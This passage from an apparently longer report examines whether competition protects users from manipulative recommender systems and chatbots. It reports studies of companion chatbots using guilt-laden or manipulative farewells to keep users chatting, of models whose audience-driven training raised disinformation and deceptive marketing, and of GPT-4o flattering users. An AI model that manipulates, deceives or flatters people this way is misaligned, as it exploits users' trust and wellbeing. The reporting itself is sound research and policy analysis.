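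The paper's headline figure of 37 percent is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish brings it down to 31. We can't tell from the audit why the chatbots behaved this way. The team talked to popular characters on some of the apps, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend might cling to users even if the model wasn't trained to retain them. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behavior comes from optimization, developers' instructions or something else.

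In an experiment to measure the effect of such replies, 1,161 Americans chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then sent a farewell. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies based on those in the audit. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange that ended in one of the same five replies or a neutral one, imagined using the app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

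| Reply to the goodbye | Further time in the chat | Further messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says it wants to tell the user one more thing | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
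| Says it needs the user and exists only for them | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five replies kept people in the chat longer than the neutral one did. Three of them also made people significantly more inclined to quit, which fits the argument from exit. But the reply that promised one more thing kept people longest, and they were no more inclined to quit than people who got a neutral goodbye. A company that tested all five and measured both time spent and users lost would keep that one.

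In a further experiment with 1,160 people, those who got the "one more thing" reply were more curious than those who got a neutral goodbye but expected no more enjoyment from continuing, so enjoyment does not explain why people stayed. It made no difference whether they had chatted for 5 minutes beforehand or 15. People at least partly noticed the manipulation, since they rated all five replies as more manipulative than the neutral one, but they had no greater wish to leave. Manipulation can therefore weaken the threat of exit not only when it is hidden, but also when people notice it and find it too minor to leave over.

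These effects are small and come from an artificial setting. Participants stayed less than two extra minutes, and the researchers had told them when to say goodbye. The people who rated their intention to quit had only read about the app. Someone whose companion says every night that it has one more thing to tell her will probably stop believing it, and she may then become more annoyed than someone who hears it once.

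Companion apps also have less to lose than a social network when they annoy people, because their users tend not to stay long. De Freitas and colleagues note that many of these apps have long sessions but high turnover. In the earlier weekly example, manipulation had to raise revenue by 91 percent to be worthwhile. If it lowers a service's weekly retention from 80 to 79 percent, a rise of about 5 percent is enough. High turnover shows that people can leave these apps easily, but it also means the company loses little revenue when someone does.

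### Why rival assistants might keep each other honest

These experiments looked at one chatbot at a time, but a person can consult several. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) ask in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* whether a user can do well with several assistants when the company behind each one has goals that differ from hers.

In their model, a user called Alice has to choose an action without knowing all the relevant facts. The assistants have information she lacks. Each company fixes in advance how its assistant will talk to users, as a company does when it releases a model. Alice knows these rules, talks to the assistants, draws the right conclusions and acts. Each company cares which action she chooses.

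The key assumption is that the companies' biases roughly cancel out. If *Uᵢ* is the value that company *i* puts on Alice's action and *u* is the value she puts on it herself, there must be weights *wᵢ*, none of them negative, and a constant *c* that make

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c ≈ u

for every action and every state of the world. No single company has to share her goals, but some mixture of them does.

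Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who asks AI assistants sponsored by drug companies for advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drug A is worth 10 to a patient and drug B is worth 6. Each drug's maker values the patient's health as the doctor does, but adds 8 if she prescribes its own drug and subtracts 8 if she prescribes the rival's.

| | Value to the patient | Value to the maker of A | Value to the maker of B | Average of the two makers |
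|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor prescribes A | 10 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Doctor prescribes B | 6 | −2 | 14 | 6 |

The average matches the patient's interest exactly. If the doctor were about to prescribe B, the average would be 6 when it could be 10, so at least one company must be doing worse than it would if she knew the truth. Here that company is the maker of A, which can gain by having its assistant give her the evidence. Her ignorance is therefore unstable. Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium she does as well as she would with a perfectly aligned assistant, as long as such an assistant could have led her to the best action.

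They prove similar results for two less demanding cases. In one, Alice reports her beliefs honestly and chooses somewhat imperfectly, and she still does nearly as well, as long as an aligned assistant could have taught her roughly what each action is worth. In the other, she tries all the assistants and then uses only the one that serves her best. This second case is closest to how people choose a subscription and needs no further assumptions about what the assistants know, but Alice must be able to measure how well each one serves her. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people gave the higher rating to the assistant that made them less willing to apologize.

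To test whether biases cancel, the team compared language models' answers to opinion polls with real people's answers. A mixture of models matched people's opinions better than any single model did. This supports the assumption that biases cancel for political and moral views, where different companies may err in different directions. It is little evidence that a bias shared by all the companies would cancel.

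Suppose that both drug companies also gain 8 each time the doctor asks their assistants another question instead of seeing her next patient. No mixture with positive weights cancels that bonus, because no company in the market loses when she keeps asking. Similarly, rival companies compete over which chatbot a person uses at midnight, but none of them gains if she goes to sleep. Flattery may work this way too. A user who suspects that one chatbot is taking her side can ask another for a second opinion, but Cheng and colleagues found that the models they tested generally approve of people too readily.

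Alice's goals also never change in this model, and she doesn't decide each month whether to come back. The model therefore shows that rival assistants can give a user good information, which is an advantage over a single feed, but not that they would avoid making her dependent.

### Models trained to win an audience

Collina and colleagues assume that Alice reasons perfectly about what assistants tell her. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) study models that learn to please an audience that judges only the message in front of it. The title refers to an essay about competition in which everyone sacrifices something valuable to keep up.

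El and Zou had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions. Another language model, simulating 20 different people, chose between them, and El and Zou trained the first model on the winning version. In a variant of the method, they also trained it to predict what the simulated people would think of each message.

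If the audience prefers a post that inflates the number of deaths in an accident, the model learns from that post, even though nobody rewarded lying itself. After training with the second method, Qwen's social media posts won 57.5 percent of contests against posts by the untrained model, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. El and Zou had told the models to be truthful.

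The results were less uniform than the title suggests. Llama's posts also became more popular after the same training, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent. One version of Qwen wrote more deceptive sales pitches, but they were barely more popular. Harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, usually by a small amount from a low starting level. The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

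El and Zou checked one result with real people, who chose the trained model's product descriptions over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent, so the simulated audience's preferences partly carried over to humans. But neither audience ever received the product. Someone who buys headphones because of a false claim about battery life will find out within a week, and in Klein and Leffler's theory, sellers stay honest because such a buyer can refuse to buy from them again. El and Zou's audiences couldn't do that, so the experiment shows what optimization does when buyers have no way to leave.

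That makes it a good description of short-term training. The users who rated GPT-4o's answers in April 2025 were also judging the message in front of them. The two theories therefore differ mainly in what they assume users know. Competition gives companies a reason to inform people who can work out what each assistant is trying to do, but if people reward whatever sounds best, it favors the company whose model learned fastest what sounds best. Most users are close to Alice when a question has a checkable answer, such as whether a piece of code runs, but closer to El and Zou's audience when they ask whether they were fair to their sister.

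### Memory and attachment

Chatbots have few network effects, but companies have started to create other switching costs. ChatGPT can remember facts from earlier conversations, so a user who has explained her job, her diet and her children's ages over two years has something to lose by switching. This is the learning cost that Farrell and Klemperer described. But unlike a video app, which stores what it has learned about users largely as numbers inside a model, a chatbot can write out much of what it remembers in ordinary sentences that the user can copy.

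Rivals have an interest in helping her switch. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, offers a prepared request that people can paste into another assistant to get a summary of what it has stored about them. They then paste that summary into Claude. Facebook similarly helped people bring over their MySpace messages. Anthropic's method works only if the old assistant complies with the request, and it transfers facts better than habits, such as giving her the amount of detail she likes in a recipe.

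Memory may also make a chatbot flatter its user more. OpenAI said this had happened with GPT-4o in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A chatbot that remembers every complaint a user has made about her manager can draw on them when it agrees with the next one. If she moves those memories to a rival chatbot, it starts with the same one-sided account.

Attachment to a particular model is harder to move. De Freitas and colleagues describe Replika users reporting something like grief when the company removed the app's erotic role-play. A larger case came in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. People missed the old model so much that the company quickly brought it back, according to *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, an introduction to an interview recorded about a week later. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, hadn't expected the backlash,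 and it changed how OpenAI plans to retire models.

Optimists can point out that OpenAI, which has close rivals, restored GPT-4o after users complained. But that same month the company had written that the model had, in rare instances, failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Some of the users who most wanted it back may have been those affected by this weakness. Users' ability to leave or complain makes a company respond to what they want now, which protects them from a service they dislike but does little for those who have become attached to one that is bad for them.

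Attachment also differs from the collective trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found among students. A person attached to a chatbot can leave without persuading anyone else to, so taking a month off together with other users would not help her. A rival can import her memories but can't offer her the same model, because only one company has it. If that company retires the model, it can end the attachment and free her to look elsewhere, so a company that wants to keep her has reason to keep the old model running.

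### What advertising changes

OpenAI bases its claim that its goals match its users' goals on subscriptions, but free users have no subscription to cancel. The possibility of ads in ChatGPT came up in the August 2025 interview. In early 2026 OpenAI began testing them in the United States on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan, and said they would not influence the chatbot's answers.

Without ads, a free user costs the company money with every question and is valuable mainly because she might subscribe, so the company has reason to help her quickly and impress her. With ads, each exchange can also earn money. Once an exchange earns more than it costs to produce, the company gains from longer conversations, and the "one more thing" reply that De Freitas and colleagues tested becomes profitable on the free plan.

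The experiments on ad load suggest that a modest number of ads would drive few people away, but people in those experiments could recognize the ads. A chatbot also makes recommendations in its own words, and users would find it much harder to notice a sponsor's influence on those. OpenAI has promised to keep sponsorship separate from recommendations, but users can't easily check.

Collina and colleagues' example of the drug companies shows that rivalry would help if each assistant had a different sponsor, because a careful user could compare their answers and the biases would tend to cancel. But advertisers usually buy space in several places at once, and a hotel chain with a large budget could sponsor every major assistant. If sponsorship affected the answers, a traveler who asked three assistants where to stay would get the same recommendation from each and might take the agreement as a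 sign of good advice.

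## What has happened when leaving was made easier or use was limited?

Governments have begun to change how easily people can leave a platform and how long they can use it. The three views predict different results, so each change tests them.

| Change | If users already punish bad treatment | If lock-in and dependence are the problem | If rivalry for scarce time is the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
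| People can take data and contacts to a rival | Little changes | Locked-in users get better treatment, dependent ones may not | Little changes, or services become more addictive |
| One firm limits its users' time | Users lose time they valued | Dependent users benefit | The time goes to rivals |
| Every firm limits its users' time | Users lose time they valued | Dependent users benefit | Services become less addictive |

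The prediction that services might become more addictive is based on multi-homing, the use of several competing services at once. Someone who can reach the same friends from two apps will find it easier to keep both, and rival apps gain most from addictive features when users split limited free time between them.

### Taking data and contacts elsewhere

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law for a few very large technology firms, directly addresses the difficulty of switching services. It requires these firms to let users export their data free of charge (portability), and it requires WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger to exchange messages with smaller services that ask to connect (interoperability).

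Interoperability could matter a good deal to the volleyball player who wants to leave her team's group chat. If her new app connects to the old one, she can keep getting practice times without persuading anyone to move. But the rule covers messages, not feeds, so it doesn't let her read her friends' Instagram posts from another app. She would still fear missing out, as many of the students did.

Viard found that AT&T and MCI cut their prices for toll-free service when American businesses could keep their numbers after switching carriers. But a business that keeps its number keeps its callers, while someone who takes an archive of her Instagram photos to another service doesn't bring her followers. Viard could also measure the effect through prices, which a free feed doesn't have. A comparable test would have to measure ad load, or how much of their time on the service people regret, among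 the users whom the new rules made freest to leave.

Paid tiers change where a platform's income comes from. Meta began selling ad-free subscriptions to Facebook and Instagram in Europe in late 2023. As in Ichihashi and Kim's model, this gives Meta less reason to tempt subscribers to stay. But subscribers still use Meta's recommender, and they are probably a minority, since few people would pay in the simulations by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues. If Meta trains one recommender on everyone, it will therefore learn mostly from users who see ads. It would be useful to know whether subscribers' visits get shorter and whether they are happier about having made them.

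### An alternative feed that almost nobody chooses

A second EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), requires large platforms to offer a feed that isn't personalized. A TikTok user can leave the personalized feed and keep her account, friends and videos, which is about as easy as leaving can get. Yet only 0.2 percent of TikTok's users choose the other feed, according to an EU official quoted in mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026), an Armenian news report.

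Defenders of platforms can reasonably take this to mean that people like personalized feeds. The alternative may also be dull, since it removes the good recommendations along with the compulsive ones. But few people change default settings, and those who mean to may put it off. In the 2020 experiment by Allcott and colleagues, far more people used time limits when given them than had said they were interested. A better test would switch a random group of users to the other feed for a month and then ask which they wanted to keep. The 0.2 percent figure does suggest that a remedy will reach very few people if they have to find a setting to use it.

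### Two hours a day for teenagers

American states have gone further and secured default limits on use. On August 26, 2026, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general of states and territories. Under the terms listed in Meta (2026), users under 18 will get two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined, and they can lift the limit only with a parent's permission. Their feeds, Stories and Reels will close between midnight and 6 a.m., and the apps will prompt them after every 15 minutes of continuous use. Direct messages are exempt from the time limit and the night-time block.

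Because messages are exempt, a girl who has used up her two hours loses the feed but can still talk to her classmates. They face the same limit, so she misses less than she would if she stopped alone. The students who would have paid to have everyone leave TikTok wanted roughly this kind of shared restriction, but for the whole service.

A two-hour daily limit also weakens a recommender's incentive to prolong the heaviest use, but not its incentive to build a daily habit. A system trained to maximize minutes of use gains nothing by tempting a teenager who would reach the limit anyway, though it still gains by prolonging the use of one who now stops after forty minutes. A system trained to maximize return visits is rewarded as much as before for bringing both teenagers back the next day.

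Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, makes a related criticism in The Korea Times' *Time limits, midnight cutoff* (2026), comparing the limit to allowing two hours of alcohol or cigarettes a day. He expects some teenagers to put the phone down still craving more. Anadolu's *What will change for teens after Meta’s landmark settlement?* explains that the settlement leaves personalized recommendations largely intact. Teenagers can choose a chronological feed or turn off autoplay, but they don't have to. Parents can impose these settings, and Meta has to remind teenagers about the chronological feed, so uptake may be higher than on TikTok.

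Adults can adopt some of the controls, such as reminders, but The Korea Times reports that Meta won't let them opt into the full set of teen restrictions. This is odd if Meta wants its users to be content for decades, because adults in the 2020 experiment gave up money to keep a feature that limited their own use.

Meta says that when teenagers are restricted on one app, "they simply move to another", and calls on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same rules. About $5.3 billion of its roughly $18 billion settlement is payable only if those two companies adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and make matching payments. If they do, Meta's own limit falls to one hour per app and its night-time block grows to nine hours.

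Meta is making the argument that Ichihashi and Kim formalized, that a firm loses its users' time if it alone holds back. Meta has an obvious interest in seeing its rivals restricted too, and its statement gives no figures for how many teenagers would move. But Indians did spend far more time on Instagram after their government banned TikTok. The one-hour limits would also apply to each service separately, which works better in Ichihashi and Kim's model than one overall cap.

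The limits might still be too loose to matter much. One hour each on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube adds up to four hours. A European Commission spokesperson quoted by Eunews (2026) said children spend a total of five hours a day on social media, and they could spend the fifth hour on a game.

A judge entered the settlement, which gave Meta six months to change its products, on the day it was announced, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The deadline is therefore late February 2027, and it is too early to say what teenagers will do with the time they no longer spend on Meta's apps. Meta has agreed to share data from consenting users with an independent research foundation. Those data could show that teenagers stopped at two hours, but researchers would need data from phones or rival platforms to see whether they then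 opened TikTok.

### What juries and regulators have decided

In their case against Meta, the states accused the company of using infinite scrolling, notifications, like counts and personalized recommendations to keep children online longer and earn more from advertising. Outlook India's *Meta’s $18 Billion Settlement Explained* quotes an internal Instagram research document from the trial: "Teens have an addict's narrative about use." The quotation reflects how teenagers described themselves and doesn't show what their use was worth to the company. The trial ended after five days without a verdict, and Meta denied wrongdoing.

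In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case that accused them of designing their services to be addictive, and awarded a young woman $6 million (*Snapchat settles with two teens during trial*, 2026). In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Morris reports in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million* that both companies plan to appeal.

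Four months before the verdict, the federal court in the FTC's case had named YouTube as a competitor of Facebook and Instagram. So competition for the same users did not stop either company from building something that a jury found negligent. This is only weak support for the view that competition for attention doesn't protect users, because the case concerned one plaintiff and the jurors weren't asked what the services would have been like without competition.

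No later case has reached a verdict. The next two teenagers settled or dropped their claims, and a school district settled with all the companies. Two more teenagers settled with Meta and Snap in October and November, before opening statements. UA.News' *Snap settles lawsuits over alleged addictive Snapchat design* reports that lawyers for one of them had blamed Snapchat's streaks, among other features. Snap's settlement terms are confidential. The next group of test cases is due in court in March 2027.

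Liability can discourage manipulation even when users stay, because it reduces what the platform earns from them. In the earlier weekly example, honesty would be more profitable only if expected penalties exceeded 109 per dependent user, about two years of revenue from an honestly treated user. Most people who overuse an app will never sue, so either the awards to those who do would have to be very large, or a regulator would have to fine the platform on everyone's behalf.

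In Europe that regulator is the European Commission, which can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover under the DSA. The law makes platforms assess and reduce the risks that their own design creates, so a company can't answer a charge simply by pointing out that users are free to leave. The Commission has made three preliminary findings on addictive design and recommendation:

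| Date in 2026 | Service | What the Commission objects to |
|---|---|---|
| February | TikTok | Infinite scroll and other features that can put people on "autopilot" |
| July | Instagram and Facebook | "Addictive" design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications |
| November | TikTok | A feed that learns from engagement and can lead people into harmful "rabbit holes" |

TikTok called the February finding "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*), and it also rejects the November one. According to NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026), Meta must change key features or risk a fine, but it disputes the allegations. In September, the Commission's spokesperson told reporters that both companies "make money at the expense of our citizens’ wellbeing". The remark fits the dependence view, but it was made at a press briefing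 and is not a finding about profit. Eunews adds that neither company had offered anything that would allow the Commission to close its cases. The case against Meta was still open when the company settled a separate one about reporting illegal content, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*.

The November finding is the most relevant to long-horizon recommenders, because an official called it the Commission's first direct challenge to recommendation based on engagement. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, as saying that users "cannot easily escape" the rabbit holes. Another remedy would be to give more weight to what users say than to what they do. The official quoted by mitk.am wants the "not interested" button to have a lasting effect,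 so that the feed doesn't return to its old recommendations.

In Hirschman's terms, this strengthens voice where exit is weak. It could help, since in Shirali's model a button for showing disinterest let users with shorter horizons correct their feeds. It does less for a user who never presses the button because she hasn't noticed a problem or her tastes have changed to match the feed.

### An agent that compares platforms

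Some computer scientists want to automate the choice of platform. A person would tell her own AI agent what she wanted, and the agent would ask several platforms for recommendations and give her the best of them. She would no longer have to leave a platform, because each request would go to all the platforms.

Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, ask when this would leave users better off than staying with one platform. The team, from Tsinghua University and the technology company Tencent, assumes that platforms can't change their items but can describe them too favorably. Suppose an item is worth *r* to the user, on a scale from 0 to 1. The platform reports

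A = r + λ(1 − r)

where λ is 0 for an honest platform and 1 for one that claims every item is perfect. The agent sees only the reports. After the user has tried an item, the agent also learns what it was really worth, but it learns nothing about the items she didn't try.

Suppose a user's original platform offers items worth 0.6 to her, and she gains access to two others, worth 0.9 and 0.1. If all three claim their items are worth 1, the agent can only choose at random, and she gets 0.53 on average, which is less than before even though she can now use a better platform. No platform gains by claiming less, because the agent would then choose it less often. Zheng and colleagues prove that it is therefore an equilibrium for all platforms to exaggerate, although they don't claim that platforms would necessarily end up there.

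The remedy is for the agent to keep a credibility record for each platform. Whenever the user tries an item, the agent calculates the difference between the platform's claim and the item's true worth, then moves the record part of the way towards that difference (20 percent in most of the experiments). It subtracts the record from the platform's next claim.

| Platform | True worth | Claim | Record after one use | Record after many uses | Score after many uses |
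|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Better | 0.9 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Poor | 0.1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Once the records have settled, the agent scores the platforms correctly even though all three are still exaggerating. The model adds random noise to each choice, so she doesn't always pick the highest-scoring platform. At the noise level in the main experiments, she gets about 0.89.

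Learning takes time, however, and each platform needs its own record. Zheng and colleagues prove that the user's gain over her original platform is at least

G − nΨ/T − δ/(2ν)

Here *G* is what she would gain if every report were accurate (0.29 in this example), *n* is the number of platforms, *T* is the number of choices so far, and Ψ is the loss from checking one platform (about 13.4 with these settings). The noise in the agent's choices, ν, is 0.1, and δ is how much a platform's overstatement can vary. If the overstatement never varies, she is sure to have gained after about 140 choices, or two weeks at ten a day. With thirty platforms and the same possible gain, she might need about 1,400 choices, or nearly five months.

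The last term is harder to control. A platform could describe its items honestly until it had a good record, then start to exaggerate. If the overstatement can vary by more than about 0.06 in this example, the guarantee disappears, however long she waits. But the guarantee is conservative. In one of the team's tests, users were clearly ahead after 128 choices, while the formula guaranteed a gain only after 1,465.

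New platforms can also leave a user worse off for a while. Suppose her original platform is worth 0.5, one new platform is perfect, and thirty others are worthless, but all of them claim to be perfect. Even if the agent can judge a platform after one try, she averages less than 0.1 over her first 16 choices, because the agent has no reason to distrust a platform it hasn't tried.

In simulated markets where platforms learned how much to exaggerate, users without credibility records did worse on average than on their original platform, regardless of how many platforms took part. With records, users did better by 0.048 on average, although about a third still did worse. In a market built from Amazon's musical instrument listings, records again reduced the damage from exaggeration, but users did no better than on their original platform. The simulated platforms in that market offered items of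 similar value, so users had little to gain by choosing among them. In both markets, value meant how closely an item matched the user's profile, not how satisfied anyone was.

In another study by the same team, *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (Hong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), language models played every part. The team took shoppers' histories from Amazon reviews, hid the last item each shopper had rated highly, and had a model write a request that the item would suit. The hidden item was among the candidates about 20% of the time when the shopper had to pick a platform first, and nearly 90% of the time when an agent asked every platform.

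As more platforms took part, the hidden item became more likely to be a candidate but less likely to reach the agent's shortlist or the shopper's basket. A longer shortlist mostly added low-ranked places that shoppers ignored. Platforms that used confident, one-sided descriptions made up a third of the supply but took 73 to 78 percent of the top places. When the agent recorded whether each platform's past claims had matched the shopper's later reviews, those platforms' share of the top places fell to 36 to 41 percent, and shoppers bought the hidden item more often.

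Hong and colleagues gave each platform a fixed style, so their experiment can't show whether platforms that exaggerate would stop once the records hurt them. In Zheng and colleagues' model, users can gain even if no platform changes its behavior, because the agent learns how much to discount each one. Such an agent could protect its user without improving how platforms treat anyone else.

Verification works in both studies because users can judge what they got. That is much more plausible for a guitar than for a chatbot's opinion of a family quarrel, where people tend to prefer flattery. If a user likes what harms her, the agent will record the manipulative platform as reliable and send her back to it. Zheng and colleagues assume that a platform earns more when the item it supplies is worth more to the user. But a platform paid by the minute would gain from being chosen and then keeping the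 user there.

The agent could also become hard to leave. In both studies, each user's agent shares its records with nobody, so after a year it has records of which platforms have misled her, and a rival agent doesn't. If she can't take the records with her, she has to learn again which platforms to trust.
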